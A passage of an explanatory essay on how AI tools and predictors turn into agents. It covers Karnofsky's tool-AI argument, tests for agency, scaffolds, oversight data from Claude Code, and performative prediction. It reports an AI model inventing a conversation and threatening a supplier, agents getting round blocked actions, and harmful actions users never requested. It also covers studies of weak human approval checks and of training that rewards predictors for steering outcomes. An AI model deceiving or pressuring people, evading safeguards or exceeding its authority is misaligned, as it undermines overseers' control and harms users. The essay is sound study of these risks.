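# How AI systems built as tools or predictors become agents

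## What separates a tool or a predictor from an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have, and would choose differently if the effects were different. Much of the software that people call AI is not an agent. A spam filter sorts messages, a weather model estimates tomorrow's rain, and a route planner displays a way to the airport, but a person decides what to do next. A tool is a system that computes and displays information or options and leaves people to act. A predictor is a model trained to estimate what is true or what comes next. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. These labels overlap, and a chatbot that summarises contracts could be all three.

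Safety researchers care about the difference because pursuing a goal, which means steering toward an outcome and adjusting when obstacles appear, can lead to dangerous behaviour. A capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal may work around people who try to correct it. It may also seek money, access or its own continued operation, because these help with almost any goal (they are known as instrumental goals). A system that pursues no goals has no use for them, so much of the danger might never arise if powerful AI could remain a tool.

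### Karnofsky's two programs

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward the best-known version of that hope. He debated it over a phone call and several weeks of email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who was defending the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. In May 2012 Karnofsky included the idea in a long public critique of the Institute, which became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, according to the forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

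His model was Google Maps. In the passage of the critique that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described software that considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no stake in which route the user takes and hence no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky then compared two programs:

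- Tool: (1) calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D; (2) report A in a form that a person can follow, with its likely results and the other actions that scored well.
- Agent: (1) calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given data set D; (2) execute A.

A tool and an agent share step 1, finding the action that scores best, and all the hard computation happens there. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky wrote the tool out as a few lines of code. A loop runs through every possible action, a prediction function estimates what each would lead to, a scoring function built from the user's request grades the result, and the last line reports the highest-scoring action. He thought only the prediction function needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. He added that someone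 could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the predictor and acted on the answers. His example was a program that queried the predictor to find out which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky granted that such an extension would probably be easy, but he saw little reason for a sensible owner to build it. He feared a greedy or malicious user far more than a runaway program. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive the car unless somebody connects the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", though many reasonable people have since found it tempting.

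He argued that a tool would have no motive to deceive, and that people could inspect its reasoning and use it to test any goal before giving that goal to an agent. In reply to objections, he said that a tool that needed more data could recommend that people collect it. He also said that a tool could help improve its own code for a set number of rounds and then stop, yielding a better tool. He thought developers who might race to build agents for the sake of power would ignore safety theory anyway, and that security measures were the right response to them.

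Holden Karnofsky's argument rested on a guess, about which he was not very confident, that intelligence involves listing and scoring possible actions as a separate step before taking any of them. If so, a programmer can always leave out the step that carries out an action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Gwern Branwen's later essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes that tools are the stable default.

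Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction was a likely reason experts did not worry about AI, but had since changed his view. The longer document behind that post, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his technical reasons. He thought that in reinforcement learning an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He did not abandon the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

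### How developers make a language model

Karnofsky was thinking of software with a visible step 1 and step 2. Today's main AI systems are trained, and nobody writes their steps by hand.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In the first and longest phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text. At each position, a program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. To produce text, software picks a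 token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

The penalty depends only on text that already exists, so no output can score better by changing anything in the world. "Predictor" is therefore a fair name for what this phase is meant to produce.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts out switching at random. Over many rounds it settles on a rule like "on below 70, off otherwise", because that rule collects more reward. When developers apply the method to a language model, the output is an answer or a series of steps, and the reward may come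 from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training then favours outputs that earn the reward, whether or not they imitate a text.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) credit much of the recent skill of AI agents to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which teaches models to plan over many steps and use tools. They say programming came first because errors surface quickly and a machine can verify the result.

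A trained model still only turns text into text. The software around it, called the scaffold, feeds it inputs, carries out its outputs and calls it again. If the model outputs a command to open a file, the scaffold opens the file and puts the contents into the model's next input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known scaffolds. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs this loop and "scaffold" for added tools and memory, but in wider usage either word covers everything around the model.

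### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper motivates this definition by comparing a firm that sets the price which maximises its profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which nobody would call an agent. The firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

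Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies to the right with probability 0.9 and to the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this should set off to the left in order to arrive on the right. By the test, the mouse is an agent if it makes this switch, but not if it keeps going right out of habit.

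This is a good question to ask about a system, but a less reliable way to measure agency. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that one can draw essentially the same causal model with or without the extra variables that stand for rules and mechanisms, and that the procedure of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one version but not the other.

A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature, and if someone opens a window, it runs the heater for longer. But if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They take the same view of reinforcement learning, in which the training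 process adapts but the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

A route planner is harder to classify because it appears to adapt, displaying another route when the map data shows that a bridge has closed. Its action, though, is the display, and the effect of that action is what drivers do in response. Suppose drivers in one city always took the second route listed. A planner that chose its display for its effect would move the best route to second place, but Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it, would keep listing the best route first.

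A chess engine passes the test for agency, but only within the game. It searches through possible continuations and picks the move whose continuations score best. If the rules in its code were changed so that a pawn vanished on reaching the last rank, the search would immediately find the loss, and the engine would hold its pawns back without any retraining. It can't adapt in this way to anything outside the game, such as the opponent's mood or its own power supply, because its computation doesn't cover them.

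A coding assistant, meaning a language model in a scaffold that can edit files and run tests, can adapt to changes in a working computer. Suppose saving a file triggers a formatting program that deletes half of the edit. The test fails, the scaffold feeds the error message back, and a good assistant finds the missing lines and tries another way, perhaps by changing the formatter's settings. The model's weights stay fixed, like those of any finished policy, but its input text changes, and a language model, unlike a thermostat, can respond to a change described in text. It does so unevenly, and Reid and colleagues list losing track of a task over long contexts and sensitivity to small changes of wording among the common failures.

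These yes-or-no verdicts hide differences in degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who include three of the people behind the test, treat agency as a set of properties: how many options a system has, how much its choices affect, how quickly and how well it adapts, how consistently it pursues one goal, and whether it tends to preserve itself. They rate a human as more agentic than a fish, and a fish as more agentic than a thermostat. They consider AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, more consistent than humans in pursuing its goal, but with far fewer options. They class GPS navigation as somewhat goal-directed, with no drive toward self-preservation.

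### Model, scaffold, whole system

The thermostat passes the test for agency only when its designers are included in the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables used to model the system, and that a coarser or finer description may change whether it contains an agent at all. For AI systems, three boundaries matter most, because goal pursuit may occur in the trained model, in the scaffold, or in the whole system that includes people.

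A shop might use a model to predict how many units it will sell at a given price, based on last month's figures. The model estimates sales of 100 units at $10, 90 at $12 and 70 at $14. It is built to be accurate and would give the same estimates whatever the shop did with them, so by the adaptation test it is not an agent. The shop then adds a short program that feeds each price to the model, multiplies the price by the predicted sales, and posts the price with the highest predicted takings on the shop's website. The predicted takings are $1,000, $1,080 and $980, so the program posts $12. Next month customers are less willing to spend, and the estimates fall to 95, 75 and 50. The program now posts $10, for predicted takings of $950. Together, the model and the program choose the price for its effect on takings and change it when that effect changes, so there is an agent at the level of the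 scaffold, although the model inside is the same as before.

If a manager reads the estimates and sets the price instead of the program, the software is a plain tool again, and the shop as a whole behaves as it did before.

The test for agency is whether a predictor's outputs vary with the effects those outputs will have. The estimates changed from one month to the next, but that doesn't make the predictor an agent, because any good predictor's outputs change as the world does.

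The same split occurs inside a standard reinforcement learning design that Kenton and colleagues analyse. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and its objective is accuracy. The actor picks whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither component has high reward as its objective. Treated as a single unit, however, the two have an incentive to influence the state of the world and the reward. Someone who did not treat the actor as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence the state or the reward.

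A system that starts out as a tool or a predictor can come to pursue goals by several routes:

- People can act on a system's answers so regularly that the people and the tool together pursue a goal.
- A published prediction can change the outcome it predicts, and training on the results can then reward predictions for their influence.
- A scaffold can run a model in a loop with tools, so that the results of one output shape the next.
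- A program can generate many outputs and keep the one that scores best.
- A hard question may require planning inside the model before any answer comes out.
- Training may produce a learned optimiser, a model that itself searches for outputs scoring well on some internal objective.
- A language model that continues a text may reproduce the behaviour of a character who has goals.
- Developers, users and markets may keep and spread the systems that get results, whether or not anyone set out to build an agent.

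## Does it matter that people, not the system, carry out the answers?

A shop manager who reads a model's sales estimates and sets the price by hand does the same job as the pricing program did. She asks the model a question, acts on its answer, looks at the result and asks again. The software never takes an action, but the loop can still steer toward an outcome because the operator (the person or organisation that puts questions to a system and acts on its answers) supplies the actions and brings back the results.

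### The loop, step by step

Suppose the manager stops asking for estimates and starts asking a chatbot for advice.

1. She asks, "How can I raise takings this month?" The goal is hers, and so is its wording. Takings are not profit, and the answer will follow the word she typed.
2. The model outputs a plan: cut the price to $10 and get a discount from the supplier to cover the difference. The discount is a subgoal, and it first appears here.
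3. She changes the price and rings the supplier. She could leave out either step.
4. She types that the supplier refused. Her choice of what to report settles what the next answer can adapt to. If she leaves out that the supplier was offended, no later advice will allow for it.
5. She asks, "What now?" The model suggests getting a quote from a rival supplier and showing it to the first one.

The second piece of advice works around an obstacle, which looks like goal pursuit from outside. It also passes the adaptation test, because the advice would have been different if the supplier had agreed. The software only displayed text, and the conversation served as the loop's memory.

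A shop whose manager consults a chatbot was already pursuing a goal before the chatbot arrived, because the manager is an agent. Using the chatbot can change who chooses the subgoals. If the manager asks what a rival supplier charges, she has already decided to look for leverage and is using the software as a tool. If she asks "What now?" and does whatever it suggests, the system finds and chooses the subgoals, while she keeps the final goal and carries out the steps. One way to tell which is happening is to keep the same person and change the advice. If she follows the advice whatever it is, the subgoals are coming from the system.

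TIME's *Anthropic Let Claude Run a Shop. Things Got Weird* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small office shop, with instructions to make a profit. The shop was a small fridge with an iPad attached. People from Andon Labs, a partner company, helped restock it, but the model decided what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging service. After employees joked about wanting cubes of tungsten, the model ordered about 40 and sold most of them at a loss. Over a month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

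### A large effect that nobody is after

A loop through people can also have large effects with no goal behind them. The standard example is a traffic paradox that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In the usual textbook version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, some through town A and the rest through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

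Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. On the first morning, a route planner calculates that Start–A–B–End takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes and correctly shows it as the fastest route. Drivers switch, and the narrow roads fill up. The new route is still the fastest, because a narrow road carrying all 4,000 drivers takes 40 minutes and the wide road takes 45. Everyone now drives for 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes, and anyone who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85. The planner's advice to each driver is correct every morning, yet each trip takes 15 minutes longer than before the link opened, which adds up to 1,000 hours a day across the city.

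The planner, the drivers and the roads form a closed loop with a large effect, because the planner's display changes the traffic it measures the next day. But nothing in the loop steers toward 80 minutes. If the city closed the link, the planner would list the old routes again, traffic would settle at 65 minutes, and no later output would be aimed at bringing the delay back. By contrast, when the manager's supplier refused, the next answer contained another way to reach the same goal.

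A planner that did pursue a goal, such as the shortest average journey, would stop displaying the link and send half the drivers each way, even though the link would then save any single driver 25 minutes. It would be steering 4,000 people toward its goal by withholding the fastest route from each of them, and they would all get home sooner than with the plain tool. Whether a loop pursues a goal is therefore a separate question from whether it does harm.

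### Whose subgoals?

People who work with AI systems appear to keep the important choices. The best data come from Claude Code, which carries out commands as well as giving advice, leaving the person to direct and approve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 16 actions per user instruction in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight where users kept control of execution.

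A classifier can identify who made a decision from a transcript more easily than whose reasoning led to it. If a user types "yes, use the second method" after reading three paragraphs from the system in its favour, the classifier may well count the user as the one who decided, even if the system's argument led to the choice.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this by varying the agent's advice. They gave 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) an hour-long task with Claude Code. The specialists had to estimate how an advice programme affected the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end it. The task included four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and instructions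 hidden from the specialists told it to make the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

Some specialists stated a preference before the agent argued for one of the options. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

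The agent had less influence on that final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of specialists recommended doing so, compared with 36% otherwise. The main analysis put the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The recommendation depended more on the estimate and a stated cost threshold, which left less room for argument. But the estimate itself resulted from the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A specialist could therefore reason independently from the estimate to a recommendation and still reach the one the agent's subgoals favoured.

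There are good reasons to doubt that the 86% figure shows specialists giving up their judgment. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that the researchers set up the agents to push particular options, that every option was reasonable, and that people can accept a sound argument without giving up their own judgment. The sample was also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out. But even if the specialists weren't careless, the analysis they did changed with the result of a coin flip.

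Independent researchers have tested how people respond to wrong AI advice. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments, released by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in July 2026, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers deliberately made the AI suggestions wrong. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw the suggestions said "I don't know" far less often, were about a third as accurate, and were nearly twice as confident.

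Expertise doesn't reliably protect people either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it.

### Is approval a real check?

In Claude Code's manual mode, the person's part in carrying out an answer is reduced to a keystroke. The software stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

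The 97% figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands and even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The gap between commands and plans fits the division of labour in the session data, since plans contain the subgoals and people seem to have views about those. But rejecting a plan may also just be a way of asking for a better one. To learn whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers would have to plant one and see whether reviewers approve it.

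Anthropic tested whether people would stop a dangerous command at a permission prompt, using 1,053 professional testers paid through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the vendor recorded the choice. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

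Anthropic ran the same commands past the classifier behind auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so adding human review to the classifier would have caught few of them.

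Anthropic sells Claude Code and was about to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were paid to complete a coding task and had no real project at risk, so they may have clicked through prompts faster than people protecting their own work. The result also doesn't show how the classifier compares with a reviewer who reads each command closely. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrote that the classifier was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

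Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. These users did have something at stake, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the sessions.

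On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. By June, 62% of users had already switched off approval prompts at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by developers, separate from how capable an agent is. A default setting is a clear example, because changing it can let the same model work without the approval it needed from a person the day before.

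Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had earlier offered a more favorable explanation of why people stop approving each step. It found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same span, users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

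That reading is plausible for software, where tests expose many mistakes. But the reasons for the interruptions, which Claude inferred from the session records, are weaker evidence of safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The data don't show how often an interruption prevented harm. The researchers note that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

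### What refusal, liability and delay are worth

The strongest case for having people carry out the answers holds even if they are poor reviewers. They can refuse, and they have a reason to be careful that no program has, because they could lose their jobs, licences or savings. They are also slow, so a bad plan unfolds over days, which gives somebody else time to notice.

People can refuse to carry out an answer, but this only works against a bad answer if it looks bad to them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, yet most testers let them through, and the specialists had nothing obvious to object to in the coin-flip advice. Refusing one step doesn't end the pursuit either. In the manager's loop, she reports the refusal and the loop continues. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to proceed. In the office shop, the model invented a conversation with somebody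 at Andon Labs, and when told that no such person existed, it output a threat to find "alternative options for restocking services". The loop stops only if the operator stops asking and no other operator is willing to take over. Refusal seems most useful when people review plans, and they turned down 39% of those.

Liability should make people check more carefully, and the 1,053 testers had none, so their 13.6% may understate what an engineer responsible for a live system would catch. But when Quattrociocchi and colleagues paid for correct answers and penalised wrong ones, over-reliance fell only slightly. A Drexel University professor quoted in Inc. Russia says the incentive to check weakens over time. After the system has worked reliably for months, an employee learns that checking rarely changes the result, yet still gets the blame when the system fails. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents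 Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a warning that heavy reliance on AI in science could leave nobody clearly responsible for the harm caused by errors and fabricated results.

Delay is a more reliable safeguard. In Anthropic's study of its own staff, which Inc. Russia summarises, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. This greatly slows the agents, and with them anybody who wants the work done. But the waiting happens between instructions, and in the Claude Code data each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Auto mode removes most of the remaining pauses between those actions. Delay protects most where people do the physical work themselves, as in the office shop, where the model could order anything but could sell only what somebody had put in the fridge.

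## Can a predictor come to shape the outcomes it predicts?

The route planner in the traffic paradox changed the traffic it measured the next day, but nothing rewarded it for doing so. Some training methods do reward a predictor for influencing outcomes, because it can lower its error by making them easier to predict as well as by improving its predictions.

A prediction is performative if publishing it or acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of such predictions for machine learning. In its opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet,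 drivers switch to it and the road fills up (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*). People may also change the data that a model reads. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be accurate if the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, the curve must then meet the diagonal somewhere, and there the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

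If the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no accurate forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified Covid example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave is above one half. Any forecast above one half is wrong because distancing always prevents the wave, and any forecast of one half or less is wrong because the wave comes.

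### A true forecast and a better-scoring one

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability f of a petrol shortage, and readers who expect one fill their tanks early, so the real probability of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5f. An editor later scores the forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − f)² if the shortage happened and f² if it didn't.

Suppose that publishing a forecast f makes the probability of a shortage 0.2 + 0.5f. The only accurate forecast is then 0.4, the solution of f = 0.2 + 0.5f, and its expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. A forecast of 0 is wrong, because shortages still happen 20% of the time, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The expected squared error for any forecast is 0.2 + 0.1f, so lowering the forecast always reduces it.

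| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, 0.4 is performatively stable and 0 is performatively optimal. A stable model has the lowest possible error on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would produce the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is evaluated on the data that result from that candidate's use.

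Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any gain in accuracy into learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means making the data easier to predict. Suppose the newspaper has been publishing a 0.4 chance of a shortage and switches to 0. If shortages still came 40% of the time, the error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. But the switch also makes shortages rarer, which lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.20. The net improvement of 0.04 therefore comes entirely from steering.

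The false forecast does some good in this case because it prevents shortages. But if the probability of a shortage were 0.3 + 0.5f, the true forecast would be 0.6 and the best-scoring one would be 1. The paper would announce that a shortage was certain, the probability would rise to 0.8, and the expected error would again be 0.20. The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not anybody wants it.

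The gap between the true forecast and the best-scoring one extends beyond this example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies rules that give honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Squared error is one such rule, and so is the penalty used to train language models. The paper proves that when forecasts do influence outcomes, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a true one. For events with two outcomes, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, but only by penalizing errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this.

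### Which ways of training reward steering?

Suppose first that the newspaper trains its model on a fixed dataset from years when nobody published forecasts and shortages came 20% of the time. A forecast of 0.2 has an average squared error of 0.16 and a forecast of 0 has one of 0.20, so training settles on 0.2. Publishing that forecast raises the real probability to 0.3. The forecast is now wrong, but its influence on shortages played no part in which model training selected.

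A model trained this way can still cause harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The records showed a lower risk because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. Doctors who relied on the model to give them less care would have harmed them and made the prediction false.

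If the newspaper retrains its model every year on the latest results, the forecast goes from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how strongly the slope of the error responds to the data, and γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum. For the newspaper the ratio is 0.5, and the distance to 0.4 halves every year.

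Retraining moves the model toward the true forecast because each round takes last year's data as given and doesn't reward the model for having caused them. Meanwhile the error rises, from 0.22 to 0.23 to 0.235 and finally to 0.24, so an editor who watched only the score might well conclude that retraining was a mistake.

Retraining can still settle on a bad outcome when several forecasts would each come true. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. A published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove correct. Under their formula, retraining drifts down to 10% if it starts just below 60% and up to 90% if it starts just above, so the first forecast can determine whether the bank survives. Checking the 90% forecast against results wouldn't expose the problem,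 because at that forecast a run does happen nine times in ten. More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Choosing among models by their results in use rewards models that steer outcomes. Suppose the newspaper gives one region a model that forecasts 0.38 and another a model that forecasts 0.42. Their expected errors are 0.238 and 0.242, so the editor keeps the first. The editor then tries variants around it, again keeps the one with the lower forecast, and after many rounds ends up with a forecast of 0. This can happen without anyone intending it and without any model representing its own influence. Telling 0.238 from 0.242 with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 scored forecasts from each version, which a large video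 platform could collect very quickly but a forecaster of bank runs never could.

Reinforcement learning on live results creates the same reward. A learner that tries forecasts at random and repeats those that scored well moves toward 0. Ordinary gradient training on the same results moves toward 0.4, because each adjustment pulls the forecast toward the outcome that occurred without accounting for the forecast's part in causing it. Someone could switch from one method to the other without changing the error measure and still think of the system as a predictor.

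### The parable and the experiment

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), colleagues argue over this question as their company prepares to launch a machine that predicts everything. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer, because if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy and push prices up. When several predictions would each come true if made, the one the machine gives determines what happens. An engineer replies that the machine only matches its answers to its expected observations.

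Whether a predictor comes to shape the outcomes it predicts depends on how it is trained. If it learns from past records and then stays fixed, nothing in its training rewards it for steering toward one outcome over another. If it makes predictions, waits for the results and adjusts by trial and error, training will tend to favor predictions that help make themselves true.

A self-fulfilling prediction may also arise without any such reward. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he will do next and tends to do what it predicts. The predictions he can follow most easily come true most often, and as the machine learns from his behaviour, his habits grow more regular. The machine doesn't need to recognise itself either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that has only learned that some forecaster is always right. To work out what that forecaster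 will announce, the predictor has to find an announcement that would still be true after people reacted to it, and it then makes that prediction itself.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the choice of training method alone can bring out steering. They call a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes auto-induced distributional shift. In their first test, a learner predicts two numbers drawn at random around zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Ordinary gradient training almost never produced this behavior.

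The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often did accept larger errors now to make later numbers easier to predict. The error measure had not changed, but a learner that had already made its own numbers easier to predict scored better when the learners were compared, so the procedure copied it.

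The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The agent was set to count only the present reward, so it should always defect, and without population-based training it did. Population-based training again changed the result, and the agent cooperated. However, Q-learning, another standard method, also led to cooperation about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no selection among learners. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, and because the agent usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate when it was also receiving the benefits of earlier cooperation. Setting a system to ignore future rewards therefore does not reliably stop it from learning to act in ways that increase them.

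Their third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article raised that user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The researchers scored the recommender, a small neural network, on how accurately it predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At the same accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence on users. The simulation guaranteed some change by design, so the experiment shows only that population-based training can increase it.

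The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its data, another would get the benefit. This nearly eliminated steering in the first two tests but did not work well in the recommender.

### What deployed systems show

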